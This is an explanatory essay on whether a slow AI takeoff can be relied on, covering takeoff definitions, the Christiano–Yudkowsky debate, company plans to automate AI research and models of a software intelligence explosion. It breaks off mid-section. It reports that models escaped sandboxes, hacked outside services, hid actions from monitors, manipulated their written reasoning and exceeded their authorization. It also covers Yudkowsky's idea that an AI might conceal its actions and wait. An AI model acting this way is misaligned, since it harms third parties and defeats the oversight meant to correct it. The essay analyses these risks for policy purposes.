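# Can a slow AI takeoff be relied upon?

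## What do slow and fast takeoff mean?

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that does research about as well as leading human experts to AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field. Researchers and forecasters have argued for decades about how long it would take. The length matters because many plans for making AI safe or governing it rely on steps that take time, such as noticing a problem, debating it, passing a law, and seeing whether the law works.

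On 6 April 2026, the independent researcher Michael Dickens published "By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy" on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the essay is about what would happen to elections, courts and civil liberties once somebody controls a superintelligence. Dickens also considers whether liberal democracy might survive if AI improves slowly enough for power to stay spread out. He does not predict a fast takeoff, but he argues that counting on a slow one is extremely risky, because nobody knows which will happen and the leading AI companies are openly trying to build AI that improves itself.

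*Superintelligence*, or ASI, is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. *Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which in turn help more.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in 2001 and 2008, and find that people have used it inconsistently since. On the loosest definition, a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, which is true of nearly every technology. On the strictest, it must have fully automated its own improvement, with no human work left. Someone who announces that RSI has begun may therefore mean that engineers write code with an AI assistant, or something far larger, so it is worth asking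 whether the automation is partial or full. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by studying *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

### Measuring the speed

The best-known durations come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists them as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one.

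Bostrom's middle category includes both a takeoff of five years, in which a country could hold an election and pass several laws, and one of five months, in which its parliament might only have time for a hearing. For planning, it is more useful to draw the line between slow and fast within that category. In this sense, a *slow takeoff* lasts years, so institutions can observe one stage before the next arrives. In a *fast takeoff*, years of progress at the earlier pace happen within months or less. The older usage survives, for example in the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which describes a fast takeoff as lasting perhaps days or even hours. Two people can therefore agree that takeoff will last eight months and still disagree about whether to call it fast.

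Measuring how long a takeoff lasts also requires defining when it starts and ends, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria for takeoff are generally ambiguous. AI does not reach human level at every task at the same time. A system may outperform professional programmers while still doing badly at tasks that a competent office junior finds easy. An observer could date the start of takeoff to when AI surpasses the programmers or to when it can also do the office junior's tasks.

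Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to get round this in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) by looking at the economy instead. Under his test, which anyone with good enough statistics could apply afterwards, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval without precedent for the world as a whole.

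In this test, "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the two intervals could overlap, every takeoff would pass, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

A more serious difficulty, described in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, is that AI could develop slowly and still fail the test, because AI-driven production may be too small a part of the economy to show up until AI is nearly transformative. Suppose AI-driven output starts at 1% of the economy and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows at 3% a year. Total output then goes from 100 to 107, 130, 233 and 736 in successive years. A one-year doubling begins shortly after the end of the second year, when output is only about 40% above where it started. No four-year doubling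 has finished by then, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though AI-driven output grew at the same rate throughout.

Economic output can also be a poor measure of what people worry about. An AI system that is very good at breaking into computers changes who holds power well before it changes world output, and regulation could keep a capable system out of most industries for years. One proposal, in the discussion of *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, is to replace "slow" and "fast" with "long duration" and "short duration", and to measure the time between levels of capability, such as the time from AI that can triple the effective amount of research labour to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. This seems closer to what a legislator or a safety team needs to know, though it brings back the problem of deciding when AI has reached each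 level.

### Start date, duration and continuity

People use "fast" and "slow" for three things that can vary separately: when takeoff starts, how long it lasts, and whether progress is continuous.

Timelines and takeoff speed are separate matters, though they are related. A forecaster who expects AI to match expert researchers within two years, and then to need another fifteen to get far beyond them, has short timelines but expects a slow takeoff. Someone could also have long timelines and expect a fast takeoff, with AI matching those researchers only after 2060 and then getting far beyond them in six weeks. Christiano's 2018 essay says that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. If the date at which superintelligence arrives is fixed, a gradual climb to that date has to start earlier than an abrupt one. Yudkowsky objected, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021),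 that the date is not fixed, since it depends on what one believes about how AI improves. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later.

*Continuous progress* is progress without sudden jumps, and it can still be fast. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles in one year, and that each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The first six doublings take a little under four years, and the next six take just under one year, with the last taking about a month. An official who watched the first six and planned for the same pace to continue would be badly wrong, even though capability never jumped from one week to the next.

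A slow takeoff could also begin with a discontinuity. One unexpected discovery could bring AI to expert level overnight, and decades of slow, difficult progress might follow.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that shows how short a continuous takeoff can be. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, capabilities rise continuously with training compute (the amount of calculation used to train an AI system) and with work on better algorithms. As AI gets better, investors pay for larger training runs and AI does more of the research, so further improvements come sooner. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

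The word "able" matters because the model tracks what AI could do. An employer may take years to put a capable system to work, so the economy might look fairly ordinary for much of that time. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* accepts that there are several reasonable ways to quantify takeoff speed.

People called this the slow position. For comparison, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply two years after that. If Davidson's three years had begun with the proposal, they would have ended a few months before the Act entered into force, and his superhuman AI would have arrived before most of the duties were due to apply.

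Davidson's numbers deserve less weight than the shape of his argument. They came from sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones, many of them educated guesses. He estimated that AI able to do all jobs would need between ten and a billion times as much training compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. His model also put human-level AI in the early 2040s, but he has since come to expect it much sooner. In a later interview, ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he gave perhaps a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years, one that could compress decades of technological development into years.

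### The dispute from Good to Christiano

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". "Unquestionably" was too strong because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other input becomes a bottleneck. Good identified the mechanism that people have debated since, but he did not show how quickly it would run.

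In 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it outran the rest of the world. Hanson expected growth to stay spread across many projects, and he asked why Yudkowsky's argument did not apply to every other tool that helps people make better tools. He also expected the first human-level AI to consist of uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post on the history of the debate, notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's version less relevant. In its account, Christiano took up the gradualist side in 2018.

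Christiano argues, without relying on uploads, that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, providing almost as much economic growth and military power as the later one. So the world should be visibly strange for some time before superintelligence arrives.

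On 14 September 2021 the two men met on a Discord server to work through their disagreement, as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works). Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in Go performance with only a small amount of new technology compared with earlier systems. Thresholds matter as well. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability might produce a very large change in behaviour. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if trials and approvals still take months.

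On Christiano's economic test, Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that no four-year doubling would come first. He mainly expected world output to stay on its ordinary trend until AI killed everyone.

Much of the exchange was about chimpanzees. A chimp has most of a human's mental equipment but far less than a tenth of a human's effect on the planet, which looks like a discontinuity in what intelligence can do. Christiano had anticipated this point, arguing that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness but engineers will select AI for it, so engineers should pick up the intermediate gains that evolution passed over. Yudkowsky replied that evolution got from something like a chimp to a human with rather few genetic changes, so some small changes in a mind's design must bring large gains in generality. This does not establish that machine learning will run into such a change. Yudkowsky's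 examples show that smooth inputs *can* give abrupt results, but not that abrupt results are likely, and he described his own scenario as one possibility among others.

### Why smooth progress so far does not settle it

Yudkowsky's last objection to Christiano is the most relevant today. Humans have never been able to read their own source code, or copy themselves and run experiments on the copies, but an AI that does AI research could. In his scenario, a company first uses such a system on a dozen internal experiments, where it helps a little. The company then has the next generation work on improving itself, likes the results and gives it ten times the computing power.

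On this view, the change comes once AI can do AI research. Before that, people make the improvements, and progress goes at roughly the speed that people and their budgets allow. Christiano would predict steady progress in AI capabilities during those years, but steady progress then is also compatible with a fast takeoff later. Bostrom called the point between the two periods the *crossover*, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Data from before the crossover therefore contains few observations of how fast AI improves after it, which is the question in dispute.

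Anybody who expected a single brilliant insight to turn useless AI into superintelligence should have lost confidence as useful AI arrived gradually. There is also a decent argument against expecting a sudden jump when AI takes over AI research, because AI does not go from doing none of a researcher's work to doing all of it. If it does a fifth, then half, then nine tenths, progress should speed up along the way, and somebody who measured carefully could see this happening. But the early speed-up may be small and the later one very large, so the measurements might become alarming only when little time is left. How much warning they would give depends on how strongly AI progress accelerates further progress, which can't be inferred from continuity alone.

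### What it means to rely on a slow takeoff

Someone relies on a slow takeoff if their plan would fail in a fast one. This is different from expecting a slow takeoff.

Such plans are attractive because, as CeSIA puts the usual case, a slow takeoff gives people time to find and correct faults in their safety measures before AI becomes much more powerful. For example, a government might make the seemingly sensible decision to wait until AI can do most AI research, study the effects for two years and then legislate. That government is relying on a slow takeoff, whatever its ministers believe about the odds. If takeoff lasts six years, waiting could produce a better law than anyone could write today. If it lasts six months, the government will have no law when it needs one and may no longer be able to enforce anything.

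A second government could share the same beliefs, including that a slow takeoff is much more likely, and still pass a provisional law now, with powers that take effect when AI reaches some measured level. If takeoff did turn out to be slow, the government would lose something, since early rules are often clumsy, but its plan can work without years of warning.

People who expect a slow takeoff still need to prepare for it. Christiano, a leading proponent of the slow-takeoff view, warned in 2018 that the takeoff would last only a few years and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared in advance.

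## What have the leading AI companies said and done about AI that builds AI?

The leading AI companies are trying to automate AI research, which makes a slow takeoff harder to rely on. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all said publicly that their models were helping to build later models, and OpenAI had set a date by which it wants an automated AI researcher. However, the companies do not all use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the same degree of automation.

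### What each company is aiming for

OpenAI has published the most specific goals. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced it had met the first deadline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

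Under this definition, a person still chooses the task and can step in when the work goes wrong. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could qualify whether it finished nearly all such tasks or only a third of them. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

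OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Supervision could mean that a scientist approves every experiment, or that a scientist reads a weekly summary of what ten thousand agents did, and OpenAI does not say which it means. The difference matters a great deal for takeoff speed, because if a scientist must approve every experiment, research can go no faster than the scientist can review them.

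OpenAI is more ambivalent about full automation. It writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and that good reasons to automate research do not necessarily make rapid RSI worth pursuing. Yet in the same post it calls progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission. The target OpenAI has set a date for is therefore automation under human supervision. It is moving towards full automation but has not promised to reach it.

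Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a stricter definition. In its *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. They write that Anthropic has not reached that point and that it is not inevitable. They give no target date, and on their timeline of how the company builds Claude, the stage at which AI closes the loop is dated "20XX?".

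Favaro and Clark mostly forecast the future rather than set out a plan. They describe three possibilities. Progress might stall, which they think unlikely. AI might do most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results, which is where they think Anthropic is heading. Or AI might build its own successors, with the supply of computing power largely setting the pace. They think the main thing Claude still lacks for this is judgement about which problems are worth working on. Anthropic says it is handing over a growing share of the work, though not that it is trying to remove people from the process, and it does not say in the post at what point it would stop.

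Google's leaders use the term RSI most loosely. In October 2026 its cofounder Sergey Brin took part in a round table on how Google had developed its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, Brin said that Google was starting out on the RSI loop and that its researchers and the model now built the next version together. He was describing a model that helps researchers. Vihan Jain, who leads the work on RSI for Gemini, added on X that the teams doing post-training (the later stage of training, which refines a model's abilities and behaviour) had begun asking for an allowance of Argon's time instead of raw chips.

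At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed at which Google released them, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. He said that people would keep overseeing the process and did not claim that it runs on its own.

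Meta's aims are vaguer. In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg gathered the company's AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a public letter that July, he wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly. The letter was mainly about giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" and gave no date for automating AI research.

None of these companies has announced a date for a system that builds its successor without human help. OpenAI's schedule for 2028 comes closest, but a human would still supervise the system.

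### Why they pursue it

On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), a personal essay on the dangers of rapid progress. In it, he is open about the competitive motive: OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research".

Pachocki compares this with a choice OpenAI made around 2017. Several of its projects had shown that AI kept improving as researchers used more computing power, so the company sought far more of it than it had planned to buy and concentrated on the few lines of research that could use it. It thought a lab that did otherwise would fall behind and lose its influence over how AI turned out. Pachocki sees automated research as a more dramatic form of the same thing, in which a lab turns computing power into research as well as trained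 models.

The trouble with this reasoning is that every lab can use it. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both go slowly, but each is more afraid of slowing down alone. Both will go fast, and each can truthfully say it had no good alternative. Pachocki seems to see this, as he stresses that he does not think greatly accelerating the research is the right thing for the field to do collectively, especially in the short term.

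Favaro and Clark describe the same problem from Anthropic's perspective. They write that one lab could pause tomorrow, but this would mostly change who is ahead, and whoever continued while the others paused could take the lead.

AI companies also stand to make a lot of money from AI that builds AI. They sell the same coding agents that speed up their own work, so a lab that improves its agents for its researchers also has a better product for its customers. Favaro and Clark imagine companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and an AI company would presumably like to be one of them. When they published, Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026).

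The companies also give safety as a reason. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He expects some future agents to bargain with, trick or blackmail people as they pursue their own objectives.

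This argument has some force. Pachocki's examples of progress on alignment and monitoring came out of general AI progress, so a lab that stopped all work on capabilities might also learn less about safety. But the argument depends on defensive work keeping up, which OpenAI itself says it cannot assume. The same argument can also be made for every new generation of models, since each creates a need for stronger defenders. Pachocki warns against letting it become an excuse for recklessness.

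### Pauses and calls for pacing

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company wants as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged in the policy to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the new version, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

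In June the company gave a different condition. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if each could verify what the others were doing. Nobody has yet built a way to verify this. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the verification regimes for earlier technologies took decades to build. So the June statement does not currently oblige Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has sometimes done so anyway. In a post at the end of August, it said that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

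OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July 2026 its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

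On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then its coming flagship model, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level of danger in its safety rules. It confined Astra to more secure environments. According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

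This evidence covers one week at one company, and OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to other models. Still, such a shift is to be expected, because chips are expensive and a researcher who can't use them for one experiment will use them for another. If the danger comes from a particular model, the shift does little harm, because work on weaker models is presumably safer. But if a restriction on one model is meant to gain time before AI becomes much more capable, it may gain very little.

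The second pause was wider. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It also seems to have stopped running them for its own staff. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that on 1 October it resumed both the training and the "internal inference" (running already trained models) of its frontier models. The second pause matters more for takeoff than the summer one did, because a lab that can't run its best models can't use them to automate its research.

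Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could find a harder one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, found several weaknesses. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

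OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though the largest training runs waited longer. A company that will accept real losses after an accident is better than one that won't. But OpenAI paused to repair its security, not to let legislators or other institutions catch up, and it ended each pause once it was satisfied with the repairs.

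At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. Withholding a release protects the public from the model and costs the company sales, but it need not slow the automation of research, since the lab can still use the model itself. The models inside a lab can also be well ahead of those on sale. Brin said that by the time people watched the video of his round table, Google would already be a couple of models further on.

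During these same months, people inside the companies began to ask for a slower pace in general. In July, employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This was the easiest of the proposals for a company to adopt alone. Evaluators can tell outsiders how fast a company is progressing, but they don't slow progress unless someone acts on what they report.

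Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in his essay that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. One reason he gives is that OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and the company's tests show that this method is becoming less reliable. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

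Google showed little sign of this over the following weeks. It released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, which Faisal describes as a sharp change from its earlier, slower schedule.

### How far to trust the companies

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) covers two OpenAI posts from a single weekend in September. In one, the company described how AI was speeding up its research, and in the other, its chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down. A cynic would say that both posts help the company, because investors will take the first as a sign that progress is about to accelerate and the second as a sign that the product is frighteningly powerful.

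Some observers take roughly this view. When Anthropic published its June post, Tom's Hardware wondered whether it was bluster, coming from a company that had said a few weeks earlier that its Mythos model was too powerful to release. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) thought that RSI had become OpenAI's "new AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's long-stated goal.) He noticed that the company's post did not say what RSI stood for.

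The cynical reading does not fit everything that the companies have disclosed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That exposes it to lawsuits and investigations, and it doesn't make the agents more attractive to customers who want them to stay within set limits. Pachocki has also admitted that his company's main method of monitoring is getting weaker, which is hard to explain as marketing. Disclosures like these deserve more belief than general warnings that some future model could be dangerous, which are easy to make and may even be good advertising.

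Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, and that Anthropic would expect to join in under conditions that do not yet exist. Fortune went further than this when it described Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause.

Claims of acceleration need at least as much care, and Google's are a good example. Google published a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in the same month as Brin's remarks. According to a Russian news article on the two, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google DeepMind had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of it as low for now. AI wrote more than three quarters of the laboratory's production code, but people still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training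 runs had gone wrong.

Brin and the safety report can both be right. Google has plainly started RSI if the term only means that a model helps to build the next one, but by October its own staff had not seen this speed up research as a whole by much. Neither source is neutral. Brin has reason to suggest that Google is keeping up with its rivals, and the laboratory has reason to find a low risk, since a high one would presumably bring calls for more safeguards. The safety report's conclusion also rests on a survey of twelve senior staff. It is harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's claim six weeks later that RSI had been a major factor in the quality and speed of the Gemini 4 releases. Perhaps the situation had changed by then, or perhaps he defined RSI more loosely.

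Insiders' forecasts have the same ambiguity. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI for an October report that they expected RSI to begin in earnest within three to twelve months. Google had already begun RSI in Brin's sense of the term. This forecast could come true without anybody outside the companies noticing much difference, or it could mean a fast takeoff is about to start.

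OpenAI met its 2026 target by its own definition, which is some evidence that its schedule is realistic, but the step from there to its 2028 target is much larger than a gap of eighteen months suggests. An AI intern that needs a person to choose its tasks and occasionally step in when it gets stuck lacks the judgement that Favaro and Clark say is still missing. Much of OpenAI's evidence for its progress concerns how much its staff use AI. For example, OpenAI says its research organisation gets 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, this figure measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

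The companies' aims do show where their money and effort are going. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that is more than $150,000, roughly the salary of another employee. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but is not prioritizing this, because automating AI research and alignment research seems more urgent. At Google, Brin has used his influence as a cofounder to move resources towards RSI. Companies do not usually make such sacrifices for a goal they don't take seriously, and this spending makes it more likely that they will automate more of the work, even if they miss their target dates.

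So it would be unwise to rely on a slow takeoff on the assumption that the companies aren't serious about building AI that builds AI, or that they will choose to stop in time. They might still fail to build it, or succeed and find that progress speeds up less than they hoped.

An outsider trying to find out which was happening would also depend on the companies for news, which can be late. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. For those three weeks, a government following the company's announcements would have believed that the pause was still on. That delay would hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff, but it would be about an eighth of a six-month one.

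## How could automated AI research speed up AI progress?

If the companies succeed, AI systems will do research that improves AI software, and the better software will give each company more or better AI researchers to improve it again. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. They think preliminary evidence suggests it could, though they describe the evidence as mixed and in some cases indirect. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

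They focus on a *software intelligence explosion*, a drastic acceleration of AI progress driven by better software alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Software here includes algorithms, code, training data and the way a lab organises its research.

### From better software to more researchers

Suppose a lab has a fixed number of chips and an AI system that does AI research as well as a good human researcher. One copy finds a way to run the system with half as much computation, so the lab can now run twice as many copies on the same chips. Or a copy might find a better way to train the next system, so that the same chips produce a more capable researcher. Either way, the lab gains research labour without hiring anyone or buying anything, and it can use that labour to find the next improvement.

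Small pieces of this loop already exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks and AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation neural networks use constantly.

Older technologies have feedback loops too. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, for instance, and this has not caused an explosion. AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over. If AI does half of a project and people do the other half, making the AI ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster, because the human half takes as long as before. If AI does everything, the whole project goes ten times faster. A better AI researcher therefore speeds up research much more under full automation than under partial automation, and most of the mathematics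 below assumes full automation.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large a fully automated workforce could be. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) of them a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Treating this as one researcher's working day gives

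10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or about 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate runs from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies currently employ thousands.

This calculation assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also assumes that the research workforce would get all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, including what its customers now use. Both assumptions are generous, but even if the central estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be 200,000 researchers.

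Twenty million researchers would probably still make a substantial difference to AI progress, though they wouldn't make it thousands of times faster, since many would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments to finish. Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case, in which AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

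The number of automated researchers could also grow quickly once they existed. The price of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If prices kept falling at those rates, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many automated researchers after eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Some of the fall in price came from better chips, so improvements in software alone would take longer to increase the number of automated researchers that much.

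### Why software can improve faster than chips

AI can also help design better chips, but a new chip has to be manufactured, and a much larger supply of chips may require new factories. Each round of that loop takes years, whereas a lab can start using better software almost as soon as it has tested it.

The *generation time* is how long one round takes, from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. Ord's examples range from decades to seconds. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds.

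An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may improve it quickly, but the model inside stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out. Improving the model itself is more powerful but takes longer, and a training run for a leading model can last three months or more. A lab can avoid some of this wait by improving an existing model through post-training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Improving software is still quick compared with building a chip factory, but nobody has yet shown that a full cycle of improvement can be completed in days.

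### When the loop speeds up

Progress does not necessarily accelerate when AI research feeds back into itself. Better software supplies more research labour, which speeds up the search for improvements, but improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress.

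To see which effect wins, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how quickly it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because the researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

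Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is what decides how long a doubling takes:

(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

If software quality doubles while the amount of labour stays the same, growth slows by a factor of 2^β. To keep growth constant, a lab must add enough researchers for E^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Software quality then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research input. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, or r.

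Now suppose that AI does all the research. The workforce consists of copies of the AI, so it grows in proportion to software quality, and E = kA for some constant k that depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, growth gets faster as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, growth slows down, although the software keeps improving.

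Setting E = kA is exactly right if the software improves by needing less compute to run, since halving the compute each AI researcher needs lets twice as many run on the same hardware. It is less obviously right if the software improves by becoming more capable. In that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable.

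### Estimates of r

The most relevant estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On these figures alone, full automation would make progress accelerate.

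For each subfield, they compared growth in research output with growth in research input. They measured output by software quality, which is roughly how much less training compute a later system needs to match an earlier one. For input, they counted the subfield's papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. If software quality doubled three times while input doubled twice, r would be about 1.5.

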